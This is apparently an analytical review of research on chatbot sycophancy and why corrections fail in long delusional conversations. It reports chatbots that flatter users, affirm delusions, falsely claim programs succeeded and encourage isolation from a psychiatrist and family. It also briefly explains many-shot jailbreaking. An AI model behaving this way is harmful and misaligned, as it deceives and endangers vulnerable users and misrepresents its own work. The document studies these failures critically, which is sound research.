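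If users who suspect flattery still ignore a correction, the cause must be something the model leaves out. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. ChatGPT hardly ever disagreed with Brooks, though, so his case doesn't show that he ignored dissent.

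A correction may fail because the user doesn't think it reflects the facts. In the model, the bot disagrees only when it has a fact that points the other way. A real user may suppose that the company has programmed the chatbot to issue disclaimers on certain topics, whatever the truth. Suppose the user believes that 60% of replies are flattery, 20% are automatic disclaimers and 20% are honest. A correction then changes the user's odds by a factor of only 1.14. An informed user discounts praise for the same reason, and the reasoning is sound if the user is right about the disclaimers. A chatbot could counter this by giving a reason specific to the user's claim, which a standard disclaimer wouldn't contain.

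Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, describe how negative information about a candidate can make even a rational voter more favourable to that candidate if the voter is suspicious of the source. Similarly, a user who believes that someone is trying to suppress their discovery could become more confident in it after a sudden correction. Other users may resist a correction simply because they want the claim to be true.

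### How far the assumptions hold

The ratio of four to one depends on some strong simplifications, and they don't all err in the same direction.

In the model, the bot draws fresh facts each round, so 12 affirmations are 12 separate reasons to believe. ChatGPT's reassurances to Brooks were closer to one opinion repeated dozens of times. If 12 affirmations all rest on a single judgment, together they should raise belief only as much as one would, from 50% to 60%, and a single correction of equal strength should cancel them all. A user who counts each repetition as new evidence will be far too confident.

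All the facts in the model are also equally strong. Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5 arbitrarily, and say that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on such choices, but the number of affirmations that a correction cancels does. Showing a user that the result of their equation changes with the choice of units is much stronger evidence than one more compliment. If such a demonstration is 130 times as probable when the theory is false as when it is true, it cancels all 12 of the trusting user's affirmations. A chatbot would therefore do better to find one decisive, checkable objection than to give a separate correction for each earlier affirmation.

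Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide some evidence that people don't give every argument equal weight. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. If participants had weighted every argument equally, they would have moved further in that direction. Instead, the chat reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations.

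Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised considerations people had overlooked. An argument the user has already thought of adds little, so a few unfamiliar objections can outweigh a larger number of familiar reasons. Making the chatbot more sycophantic shrank the effect, but it still didn't push people further apart than no chat at all. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite of the main result. The chats were brief and about unfamiliar decisions, so they don't rule out spirals over weeks, but they show that a flattering chatbot can still change people's minds in the other direction.

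In the model, the user has perfect memory, and their belief stays lower after a correction unless new evidence raises it again. The continued influence effect suggests this is too optimistic.

In the model, the claim has only two possible answers. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* lists this among the model's main limitations, along with its idealised user. With a real theory, a user can drop one equation and adopt a slightly different version, which the chatbot then praises. Batista and Griffiths' mathematical analysis allows for many hypotheses. In it, a user who sees only examples that fit their current guess grows more certain of it but is, on average, no closer to the truth than at the start.

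The simulated bot also responds only to the user's latest opinion, whereas a real chatbot bases its replies on a conversation that includes its own earlier praise. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models influence in human-chatbot dialogue, treats the chatbot's effect on its own later messages as a separate pathway.

The user in the model has no stake in the answer either. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a motive, the user's love of flattery. The user's belief is represented by *x*, the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when the user is undecided. If the user has no initial leaning, *x* changes at the rate *ax* − 2*r* sinh *x*. The first term is the feedback from the chatbot, where *a* is the strength of its echoing multiplied by the user's love of flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards doubt, with a strength set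 by *r*.

If *a* is less than 2*r*, the user always drifts back to being undecided. If *a* is greater, the user settles into one of two stable states, one on each side. A correction too weak to push the user past the midpoint then has no lasting effect, because the feedback carries them back. In this model, ten weak corrections spread over ten days could achieve less than one strong one. Ghosh and colleagues also find that outside evidence can move the user from the delusional state to the accurate one if it is strong and authentic enough. But they have no data from people, and the result assumes that the user gives the evidence the same weight no matter how convinced they already are.

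Finally, the user in the original model hears only from the bot, but Brooks could ask Gemini, and most users have friends or relatives who might object. Konigsberg adds a second person, who talks to the user for ten rounds afterwards and assumes the user is honest. If the bot always flatters and may invent facts, this person's belief in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower on average than if the user had talked to an impartial bot. With an informed user, the gap is 9.8 points.

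Much of what Konigsberg calls contagion is lost knowledge. An informed user who has learned to ignore the bot stays near 50% and has little to pass on, while someone who had talked to an impartial bot could have passed on the truth. The second person in this model also knows nothing about the question beforehand and never challenges the user. A friend who knew some mathematics could have corrected Brooks without having first praised his theory, as his chatbot had.

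## Why do corrections weaken as a conversation grows longer?

A correction late in a long conversation may fail because the chatbot soon goes back on it or because the user has become harder to persuade. By then the chatbot has often praised the user's theory for weeks, and that praise is still in its context when it writes the correction. The user has also had those weeks to become convinced. Most of the evidence concerns the chatbot, because researchers can give a model any conversation and see how it continues.

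### How a conversation shapes the next reply

Language models adapt to the text in their context, an ability called *in-context learning*. If the context contains three questions with rhyming answers, the model will probably answer the fourth in rhyme too, without being retrained. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) argue in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the same ability lets a chatbot take on a user's delusion. The more text in the conversation treats the delusion as real, the more likely the next reply is to do the same, and this effect can override patterns from the model's training.

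Early chatbots could keep little of a long conversation in context. The original ChatGPT took in only about 3,000 words at a time, so its first affirmations dropped out after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now take in several hundred thousand words.

In *many-shot jailbreaking*, an attacker exploits in-context learning to break a model's safety training, filling the context with examples of the model doing something it would normally refuse to do. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to do it. Nicholls and colleagues think the same mechanism may work when the user doesn't intend an attack, as in a delusional spiral. Two hundred replies that praise a user's theory in effect serve as examples of how to answer that user.

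A model can also drift towards the user's view without becoming more flattering. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) warns that the context of long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. Praise was rare in the replies that Nicholls and colleagues examined, and several of the most harmful contained none. Those replies treated the delusion as true and continued on that basis. In this way, a chatbot can stop correcting a false belief without ever retracting its earlier correction.

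Models don't accept everything that a user repeats. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the user kept repeating one false statement. The best model endorsed it in 0.08% of its replies and the worst in 12.3%, and some models switched unpredictably between endorsing and rejecting it. One example was that a square has five sides, which is much easier to reject than a new theory of numbers.

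Delusional claims seem harder for models to keep rejecting. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had models talk with simulated users who held such beliefs, and tried several ways of getting the models to disagree. These included instructing the model on the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own behaviour partway through. Each produced explicit pushback, but when the simulated user returned to the original claims, the model was affirming them again within a few turns.

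When Luthra presented the claims in isolation, the models criticised them correctly. Stating the user's seniority had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content. Luthra's best explanation is that the model conditions on its own earlier affirmations, so a brief correction can't outweigh everything before it.

Luthra hasn't tested this explanation and describes it as a hypothesis. Taking a claim out of the conversation removes the model's affirmations, but also the user, the story and whatever the user wanted help with. A better test would replace the affirmations with neutral replies and change nothing else. The samples were also small, and most of the interventions used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5 (the post's summary mentions Haiku 4.5 in one place). Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that chatbots withdrew corrections, but not whether a person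 would have believed them.

### How long the influence lasts

Logs of real users give some idea of how strongly a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues returned to the logs of the 19 users and looked only at which messages endorsed a delusion. The users endorsed one in 15.3% of their messages, and the chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

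The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every message that endorses a delusion pushes later messages toward doing the same. The push fades by a fixed proportion with each turn, and overlapping pushes add up. The model has four pathways, because the user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's. For each pathway, the researchers estimated how strong the push is and how long it takes to lose half its strength.

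| Pathway | Strength of one push | Half-life, in turns | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-lives are measured only in turns of the party being influenced.

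A user's delusional message has by far the strongest initial effect on the chatbot, but it loses more than three-quarters of that effect after one turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its later ones much less at first, but that effect keeps about 76% of its strength from one turn to the next. If every message endorsed the delusion, the chatbot's effect on itself would build up to about four times that of a single message, while the user's effect on the chatbot would reach only 1.3 times (my calculation from the half-lives). The chatbots also endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, so more of their messages contributed to this buildup.

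This is why the chatbot's consistency with itself was the strongest pathway overall. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. The users' influence on themselves was that strong in only 2.8% of their messages. Researchers are working to make models more consistent, which helps when the earlier replies were right, but Mehta and colleagues call self-consistency a double-edged sword.

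To test whether the chatbots were only echoing their users, the researchers fitted a second version of their model in which a user's delusion depends only on the user's own earlier messages. This version fitted the logs significantly worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for the full model's three extra parameters), so the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user would write next.

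The researchers acknowledge that prediction over time doesn't prove cause. If both parties spend an hour on the same delusional topic, each one's messages will help to predict the other's, whoever is leading the conversation. A chatbot's apparent influence on itself could also come from something that affects all of its replies, such as saved memories or a persona that the user asked for. The labels may add to the problem, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, which could make neighbouring labels too similar. When it marked a message as delusional, most human raters disagreed in about a quarter of cases for chatbot messages and a third for user messages.

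The study's main limitation for understanding corrections is that it modelled only whether a message endorsed a delusion. It treated a correction such as "Your formula does not break encryption" the same as an unrelated message, so its estimates can't show how much a correction counteracts a delusion.

The estimates suggest that if a correction only interrupts the endorsements, about 76% of their accumulated influence on the chatbot's later replies would remain after one such correction, and about 25% after five in a row. After a single correction, the chatbot would therefore be likely to start endorsing the belief again, much as Luthra's models did. A clear correction with reasons may work better than an interruption, but nobody has estimated by how much.

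### When a longer history makes a model more careful

Nicholls and colleagues tested how different models respond to the same history. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant went along with him for 116 turns. By the end, it had taken the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness.

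Five models then answered 12 test messages from Lee with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. The format did not show the models that another model had written the earlier replies. People scored each answer from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on four safe ones, such as challenging it. The averages below also include a few messages that the models answered only with the full history.

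| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Change as the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
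| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

Gemini's score for challenging the delusion or offering another explanation, the closest score to a measure of corrections, fell from 1.75 with no conversation history to 0.25 after 50 turns. Yet when the researchers revealed at the end that they had been running a test, Gemini accurately described its failures, including that it had reinforced the delusions. This fits Luthra's finding that a model can criticise a claim in isolation and still affirm it in conversation.

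GPT-5.2 and Claude corrected Lee more firmly when they had the conversation history. With no history, GPT-5.2 read Lee's claim to be the simulation's administrator as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. With the history, it cited his earlier statements as warning signs and said it should have redirected him sooner. Length alone therefore doesn't determine whether a chatbot will correct a user. But even Claude was inconsistent after 116 turns. In a few replies it accepted the delusion in order to argue against acting on it, and in one it told Lee that it wasn't denying his "awakening".

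Lee was much more unwell by turn 116 than at the start, so the models that became more careful with the longer history may have been responding to clearer signs of illness. A user who writes calmly about a mathematical theory might never give such signs, even in a very long conversation. The test also used only one conversation and, in nearly every case, one reply per message, so it can't show whether a model would have maintained its correction in later turns.

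In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 users who had reported psychological harm. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages and had each model reply to every user message in turn. After each reply, they replaced it with the original chatbot's reply before continuing. To study the effect of conversation length, they included as many as several hundred earlier messages from the same conversation.

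With 350 extra messages of history, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 30.0% without the extra messages. With a longer history, GPT-5.4 also gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less. Only long conversations can supply 350 earlier messages, so the groups may differ in more than length, and I'd treat the size of the increase as approximate.

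The researchers also tested whether the extra messages mattered only because they contained more bad replies to imitate, by adjusting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The extra messages had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

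This doesn't fit well with the simplest form of Luthra's explanation. If a model only copied its own affirmations, adjusting for them should have removed most of the effect of length. But the user's messages and the shared story also accumulate, and a count of earlier endorsements measures neither. A longer history made the replies more delusional but not detectably more sycophantic, so a user who watches for excessive praise could miss the change.

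One doubt about this method is that GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and a newer model might never have let the conversation get that far. But a new model may well have to continue such a conversation, because people switch models partway through and companies replace the model behind an app.

### Newer models and the apps people use

An OpenAI spokesperson said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, were suing the company at the time. The spokesperson gave referrals to crisis helplines and other real-world help as examples of safeguards, but didn't mention corrections or say how much the safeguards weakened.

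According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. The company announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which is about risks that emerge gradually.

Outside researchers had paid little attention to long conversations. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Delusion* that most earlier work on mental-health safety looked at general therapeutic quality or at whether a model detects a crisis in a single message. Researchers also usually test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, while most people talk to a chatbot in an app or on a website.

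Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared conversations on the ChatGPT website with conversations through the API. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in each setting. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand for the website conversations.

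Averaged over the whole conversation, the two models on the website referred the user to outside help about equally often, but they did so at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked on the fourth turn and then declined. GPT-5's started low and increased until near the end, when a user in a deepening spiral would presumably need them most.

The results were less encouraging for pushback, which is closer to a correction than a referral is. GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o, but it was still more likely to flatter the user than to disagree, and it averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn.

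The comparison also raises doubts about studies that use only the API. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, but by October the ratio had reversed. A finding about how a model behaves in long conversations may therefore apply only to the version tested and the way it was accessed. The audit was small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours).

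In the most recent large test, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released up to July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The consumer apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the API.

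That is a large improvement, but the conversations averaged only about 20 messages, and a model that holds firm for 20 messages may not do so for 2,000. The real histories in *DelusionEval* show a similar but less even improvement. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, but one version of Grok 4.20 still showed it in about 70%. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Newer and larger models were not always better, and every model showed some of the harmful behaviours.

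### What changes for the user

A chatbot that clearly corrects a user after three weeks, and keeps to the correction, still has to persuade someone who is probably much more confident in the false belief than on the first day. In the earlier calculation based on Chandra and colleagues' model, one correction hardly changed the belief of a trusting user who had already received a dozen affirmations.

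The user has also put a great deal of time into the belief. According to Adler, the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. By the end, Brooks had also written to government agencies to warn them about his discovery. Accepting a correction at that point means accepting that the work was worthless and the warnings were false alarms, which gives a person a reason to look for a flaw in the correction. This seems plausible to me, but none of the studies here measured whether people who have spent more time on a belief are harder to correct. The closest evidence is from the 2024 conspiracy trial, where the effect was weaker among people who called their theory very important, but someone can care deeply about a theory they've spent little time on.

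Long conversations can also cut people off from others who might support the correction. Nicholls and colleagues describe how family, friends and clinicians can come to seem less credible than the chatbot. In their tests, some models directly encouraged this isolation. GPT-4o approved of hiding the simulation theory from Lee's psychiatrist and called the conversation a "sanctuary". Gemini refused to help Lee explain the theory to his family, saying they might see it as a breakdown and try to intervene. If the chatbot then corrected Lee, he would have nobody else to confirm the correction and would have to weigh it against everything the chatbot had told him before.

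The user would also need to know why the chatbot was contradicting what it said earlier. Nicholls and colleagues worry that a sudden reversal could feel like gaslighting or abandonment, and could leave the user still holding the belief but without the chatbot that helped to build it. Their study had no human participants, so it did not test this.

### Does length cause the belief or follow from it?

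In the published cases, long conversations and firm false beliefs occur together. This doesn't show that length makes people harder to correct, because people who are already convinced have more reason to keep talking. Cause is similarly unclear in the 19 users' logs, where longer conversations followed grand praise.

Selection can make corrections appear to weaken even if nobody becomes harder to persuade. Suppose 1,000 users hold a false belief. Half are easy to persuade, and each correction has an 80% chance of changing such a user's mind. The other half are stubborn, and for each of them the chance is 10%. These chances never change, and anyone who is persuaded ends the conversation.

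| Correction | Users still in the conversation | Users persuaded | Share persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Second | 550 | 125 | 23% |
| Third | 425 | about 57 | 13% |

Each correction in these logs works exactly as well on any given person as the first one did. Corrections appear to lose more than two-thirds of their effect by the third attempt because the easily persuaded users have left, and most of those who remain are stubborn.

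Other factors could cause both the long conversation and the false belief. Someone in a manic episode may sleep little, write all night and feel certain they have made a great discovery. Nicholls and colleagues list mood disorders, stimulant use, social isolation and disrupted sleep among the circumstances of documented cases, though some of the people had no psychiatric history.

Mehta and colleagues take seriously the possibility that these users would have become deluded whatever the chatbot wrote. They note that radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Their comparison with the one-way model is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo users, but it can't rule out that a worsening illness changed both sides of the conversation, with the user writing stranger messages and the chatbot following.

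Recruitment adds to the difficulty, because the donated logs come from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. Someone who spent 300 hours discussing a novel has no reason to donate a log to such a study, and neither does someone who accepted a correction on the second day and forgot about it. Without logs from such people, we can't tell how often a long conversation leads to a false belief, or how often an early correction prevents one.

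The tests on models largely avoid these problems because the researchers decide how much history a model receives. They are good evidence that a longer history can change a chatbot's replies. No equivalent test exists for users, because researchers would have to assign some people to weeks of affirmation, and Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce such episodes. It is therefore still an inference that the same correction persuades a person less on the twentieth day than on the first.

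If a correction does persuade less late in a conversation, the user may still give up the belief. Brooks gave up his at the end of his three weeks, when he had invested more time and received more affirmations than at any earlier point. The difference was that he now had a second opinion from outside the conversation.

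## How do trust, warmth and tone change what a correction is worth?

Gemini ended Allan Brooks's belief with an estimate that ChatGPT could have given him three weeks earlier. The same words can be more or less persuasive depending on *source credibility*, which is how expert and how trustworthy the listener thinks the speaker is. A user may see one of these qualities in a chatbot without the other. For example, a user may think that a chatbot knows a lot of mathematics but tells people what they want to hear, or may find a companion chatbot sincere but doubt that it knows any physics.

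A correction is normally more effective when it comes from a credible source. But when a chatbot has praised a theory for weeks before correcting it, a user who finds the chatbot credible has a reason to believe the earlier praise as well as the correction.

### Correction by the same chatbot or by someone else

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's false claim. The researchers recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with "Drew", a chatbot introduced as friendly and interested in people's lives. Drew began with small talk, such as asking how their day was going and mentioning that its favourite cuisine was Italian. It then made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how far they believed the claim, and more small talk followed.

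Each participant then received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry, or from a webpage, chosen at random. The correction included a request for the person's reasoning, evidence against it and an invitation to reflect.

| Who made the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
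| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how much their belief fell, but people who heard Drew correct itself rated it significantly higher on trustworthiness and expertise. Some of them took the correction as a sign of honesty. In the other groups, some people reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness, and one felt that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover a wish to lie.

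Sen and Lee slightly overstate their results when they conclude that all three corrections worked equally well and that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. The statistical tests correspond to 102 people, or about 34 per group, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Dr Kerry could really have been anywhere from about half a point less effective than Drew to a full point more effective. Participants rated Drew only at the end, so the ratings show that Drew finished with more credibility when it corrected itself, but not whether it had lost any.

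The connection people felt with Drew also seemed to matter, but only when Drew made the correction. In that group, people who said they had disclosed more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). When Dr Kerry or the webpage made the correction, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee recommend that designers treat rapport as a way to make later corrections more persuasive.

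One correlation in about 34 people is weak evidence for that. Sen and Lee measured connection rather than assigning it, so the correlation may have other explanations. People who open up to a chatbot may also read its messages more carefully. People also filled in the questionnaire after the conversation, so those who found the correction convincing may have felt closer to Drew as a result. A larger statistical model with four measures of the relationship accounts for 82.5% of the variation in belief change, while self-disclosure alone accounts for about 15%. That gap is surprisingly large, and Sen and Lee searched through many combinations of measures, so the simple correlation is the safer guide.

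The stakes were also low. Someone who learns that spinach is a mediocre source of iron loses nothing and can go on liking Drew. Jonathan Gavalas, according to his father's lawsuit, believed that a chatbot was his wife. Correcting that belief challenges the relationship, so a user who accepts the correction would lose the closeness that might make it persuasive.

Sen and Lee use a distinction from research on trust between people, which separates failures of competence, where the speaker got something wrong, from failures of integrity, where the speaker was dishonest. Finding and fixing the mistake works best after a failure of competence. Drew's failure was of this kind, and he made only one mistake, about nutrition. But ChatGPT told Brooks that its programs had succeeded when they hadn't, which a user who found out might well regard as lying. In the research on robots that Sen and Lee cite,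 no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures.

It's also debatable whether a chatbot's credibility is worth saving. Some people in the self-correction group said they now trusted Drew's statements more, which helps if the next statements are true. But if a chatbot has praised an empty theory for weeks and may do so again a few turns later, lower trust is more accurate. The outside corrections reduced the false belief about as much as self-correction did and left people warier of the chatbot that had misled them, which may be better for a user in a delusional spiral.

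### Relying on an assistant that is always wrong

People could protect themselves from an unreliable chatbot if they noticed how often it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether they do. In each of its four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first three experiments, the adviser was always a language model.

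The model established a track record by arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched if the model had always been right | Switched if it had always been wrong |
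|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they learned to rely less on the model that had misled them. Without feedback, the model's record didn't significantly change how much they relied on it, and in the third experiment the always-wrong model still persuaded 48% of people to give up a right answer, even though they had been 95% confident in those answers on average.

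The 67% is also worrying, because the model in the third experiment argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation whatever its record. Participants who had checked it four times and found it right each time were more likely to accept that false answer. A chatbot that has been reliably right about recipes and office work, as ChatGPT seemed to be for Brooks, may earn trust that it doesn't deserve when the subject changes to number theory.

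Trust was high from the first conversation and mostly fell after that, although the researchers had expected people to start out cautious and gain trust as the model proved itself. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people agreed with language models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A good record helped the models much more than it helped the humans.

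In the second experiment, people who received no feedback thought the always-wrong model had made more incorrect statements than the always-right one, with average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale. But they followed its advice just as often.

### When the truth has an advantage

The researchers also pooled conversations from all four experiments, keeping those in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record didn't indicate whether it was right. The model persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the true answer and 71% when it argued for the false one. The true answer's advantage was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

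Nearly all of the difference came from people who had been right, because they became much harder to mislead as their confidence rose. People who had been wrong were almost as easy to correct even when they were more confident. The researchers estimate that a model arguing for the truth would persuade 83% of those who were 50% sure of a wrong answer and 77% of those who were 90% sure.

This is mildly good news for corrections, since it suggests that confidence alone needn't stop a person from accepting one. But the experiments used quiz questions, and no participant had spent weeks on an answer or warned a government agency about it. A user who is confident in a private theory has also put effort and hope into it and received a lot of praise for it, and the experiments measured none of these.

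A language model labelled the tactics in each conversation, and flattery was the one most consistently associated with success. When the chatbot flattered someone who disagreed with it, the odds of persuading them were about 1.5 times as high. The odds were about 2.5 times as high when the flattery came in the chatbot's first message, after adjusting for whether the person had opened with a disagreement or a question. Nobody assigned the flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion. If flattery does make people easier to persuade, it would help falsehoods as well as corrections.

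### Two statements from one source

A user in a delusional spiral is usually like the participants who received no feedback. Nobody tells the user whether the chatbot's answers are right, and when experts fail to reply, the chatbot can offer a flattering explanation for their silence. The user then has to judge a correction by what is in the conversation.

Suppose a chatbot treats the resonance theory's equation, *R = t + f*, as sound for forty turns, then says it is meaningless. The user can't decide which position to believe by judging the chatbot's credibility, because the chatbot took both. If it is an expert, it was presumably also an expert when it accepted the equation, and if it makes things up, it may have made up the objection too.

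An ideal reasoner who knew how strongly the chatbot leaned towards praise would give its objection more weight. Most users don't know this, and the other cues in the conversation favour the old belief. Forty statements support that belief and one contradicts it, all of them fluent and confident in tone, and the user hopes the forty are right. Asking the chatbot which statement it stands by only produces another statement from the same source, and a sycophantic model may base its answer on how the user phrases the question.

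A correction is unlikely to persuade a user if the chatbot then backs down. In the experiments above, models that disagreed with a participant persuaded them 71% of the time when they held firm and 8% of the time when they conceded. Concessions rose from 0.8% of first conversations in a session to 9.0% of fifth ones, but almost all of them came when the model had instructions to defend a false answer. Models conceded in only one of the 1,467 conversations in which they argued for the truth. However, these models had instructions to persuade, and an everyday chatbot has no such instructions to keep it from abandoning a correction.

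The user needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chatbot. With *R = t + f*, the user can get it by redoing the sum in different units. Like the feedback in the experiments, this shows which of the two statements was wrong. It also gives the user a reason to doubt the chatbot's other praise. Brooks couldn't check ChatGPT's encryption programs himself, so he needed feedback from another source.

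### Advice that takes the user's side

Trust also depends on whether the chatbot agrees with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this with personal disputes, where the user's claim is "I was in the right". They first found that 11 models, when giving advice, affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

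They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

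People also rated the endorsing model's replies as 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. According to Stanford University (2026), they rated the two kinds of model as equally objective. One likely reason is that the endorsing replies rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. In a separate experiment, the endorsement had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

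In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the large study of political persuasion, objects to the comparison. Tappin points out that the disapproving model was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The human advice came mostly from strangers on Reddit and from advice columnists. Someone who didn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel would probably ask a partner or a friend, who might take their side just as readily. Tappin accepts that the experiments measure well what happens when a chatbot is more sycophantic rather than less, but they don't show that people are worse off than if they had never used a chatbot.

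Cheng and colleagues have not answered Tappin directly, but they replied to a letter in *Science* that raised a similar question about the human baseline. The letter and the reply are both titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In the reply, they agree that any single baseline is imperfect, but argue that third parties with no stake in the dispute are a reasonable one because people often see AI as a neutral outside opinion. They leave open whether people closer to the user would differ from the models more or less.

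Tappin's objection matters less for the study of corrections, where the useful comparison is between a chatbot that endorses a belief and one that contradicts it. The lack of a neutral group matters more. The experiments left one out because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, but without it we can't tell how much of the one-point difference came from endorsement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. If much of it came from disapproval, participants were responding to something quite like a correction, and it came from a model they liked less.

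A model instructed to condemn the user is unusually harsh, so the experiment may exaggerate how much honesty hurts a chatbot's standing with users. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used a milder contrast and still found lower ratings. On a five-point scale, people discussing opinions rated a model with an "objective" persona about 0.8 points lower on respect and about 0.6 points lower on satisfaction than an ordinary model.

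### What warmth does to the model

A warm tone could affect whether the chatbot makes a correction at all, or how the user takes it. The evidence about the chatbot's behavior is much better than the evidence about the user's response.

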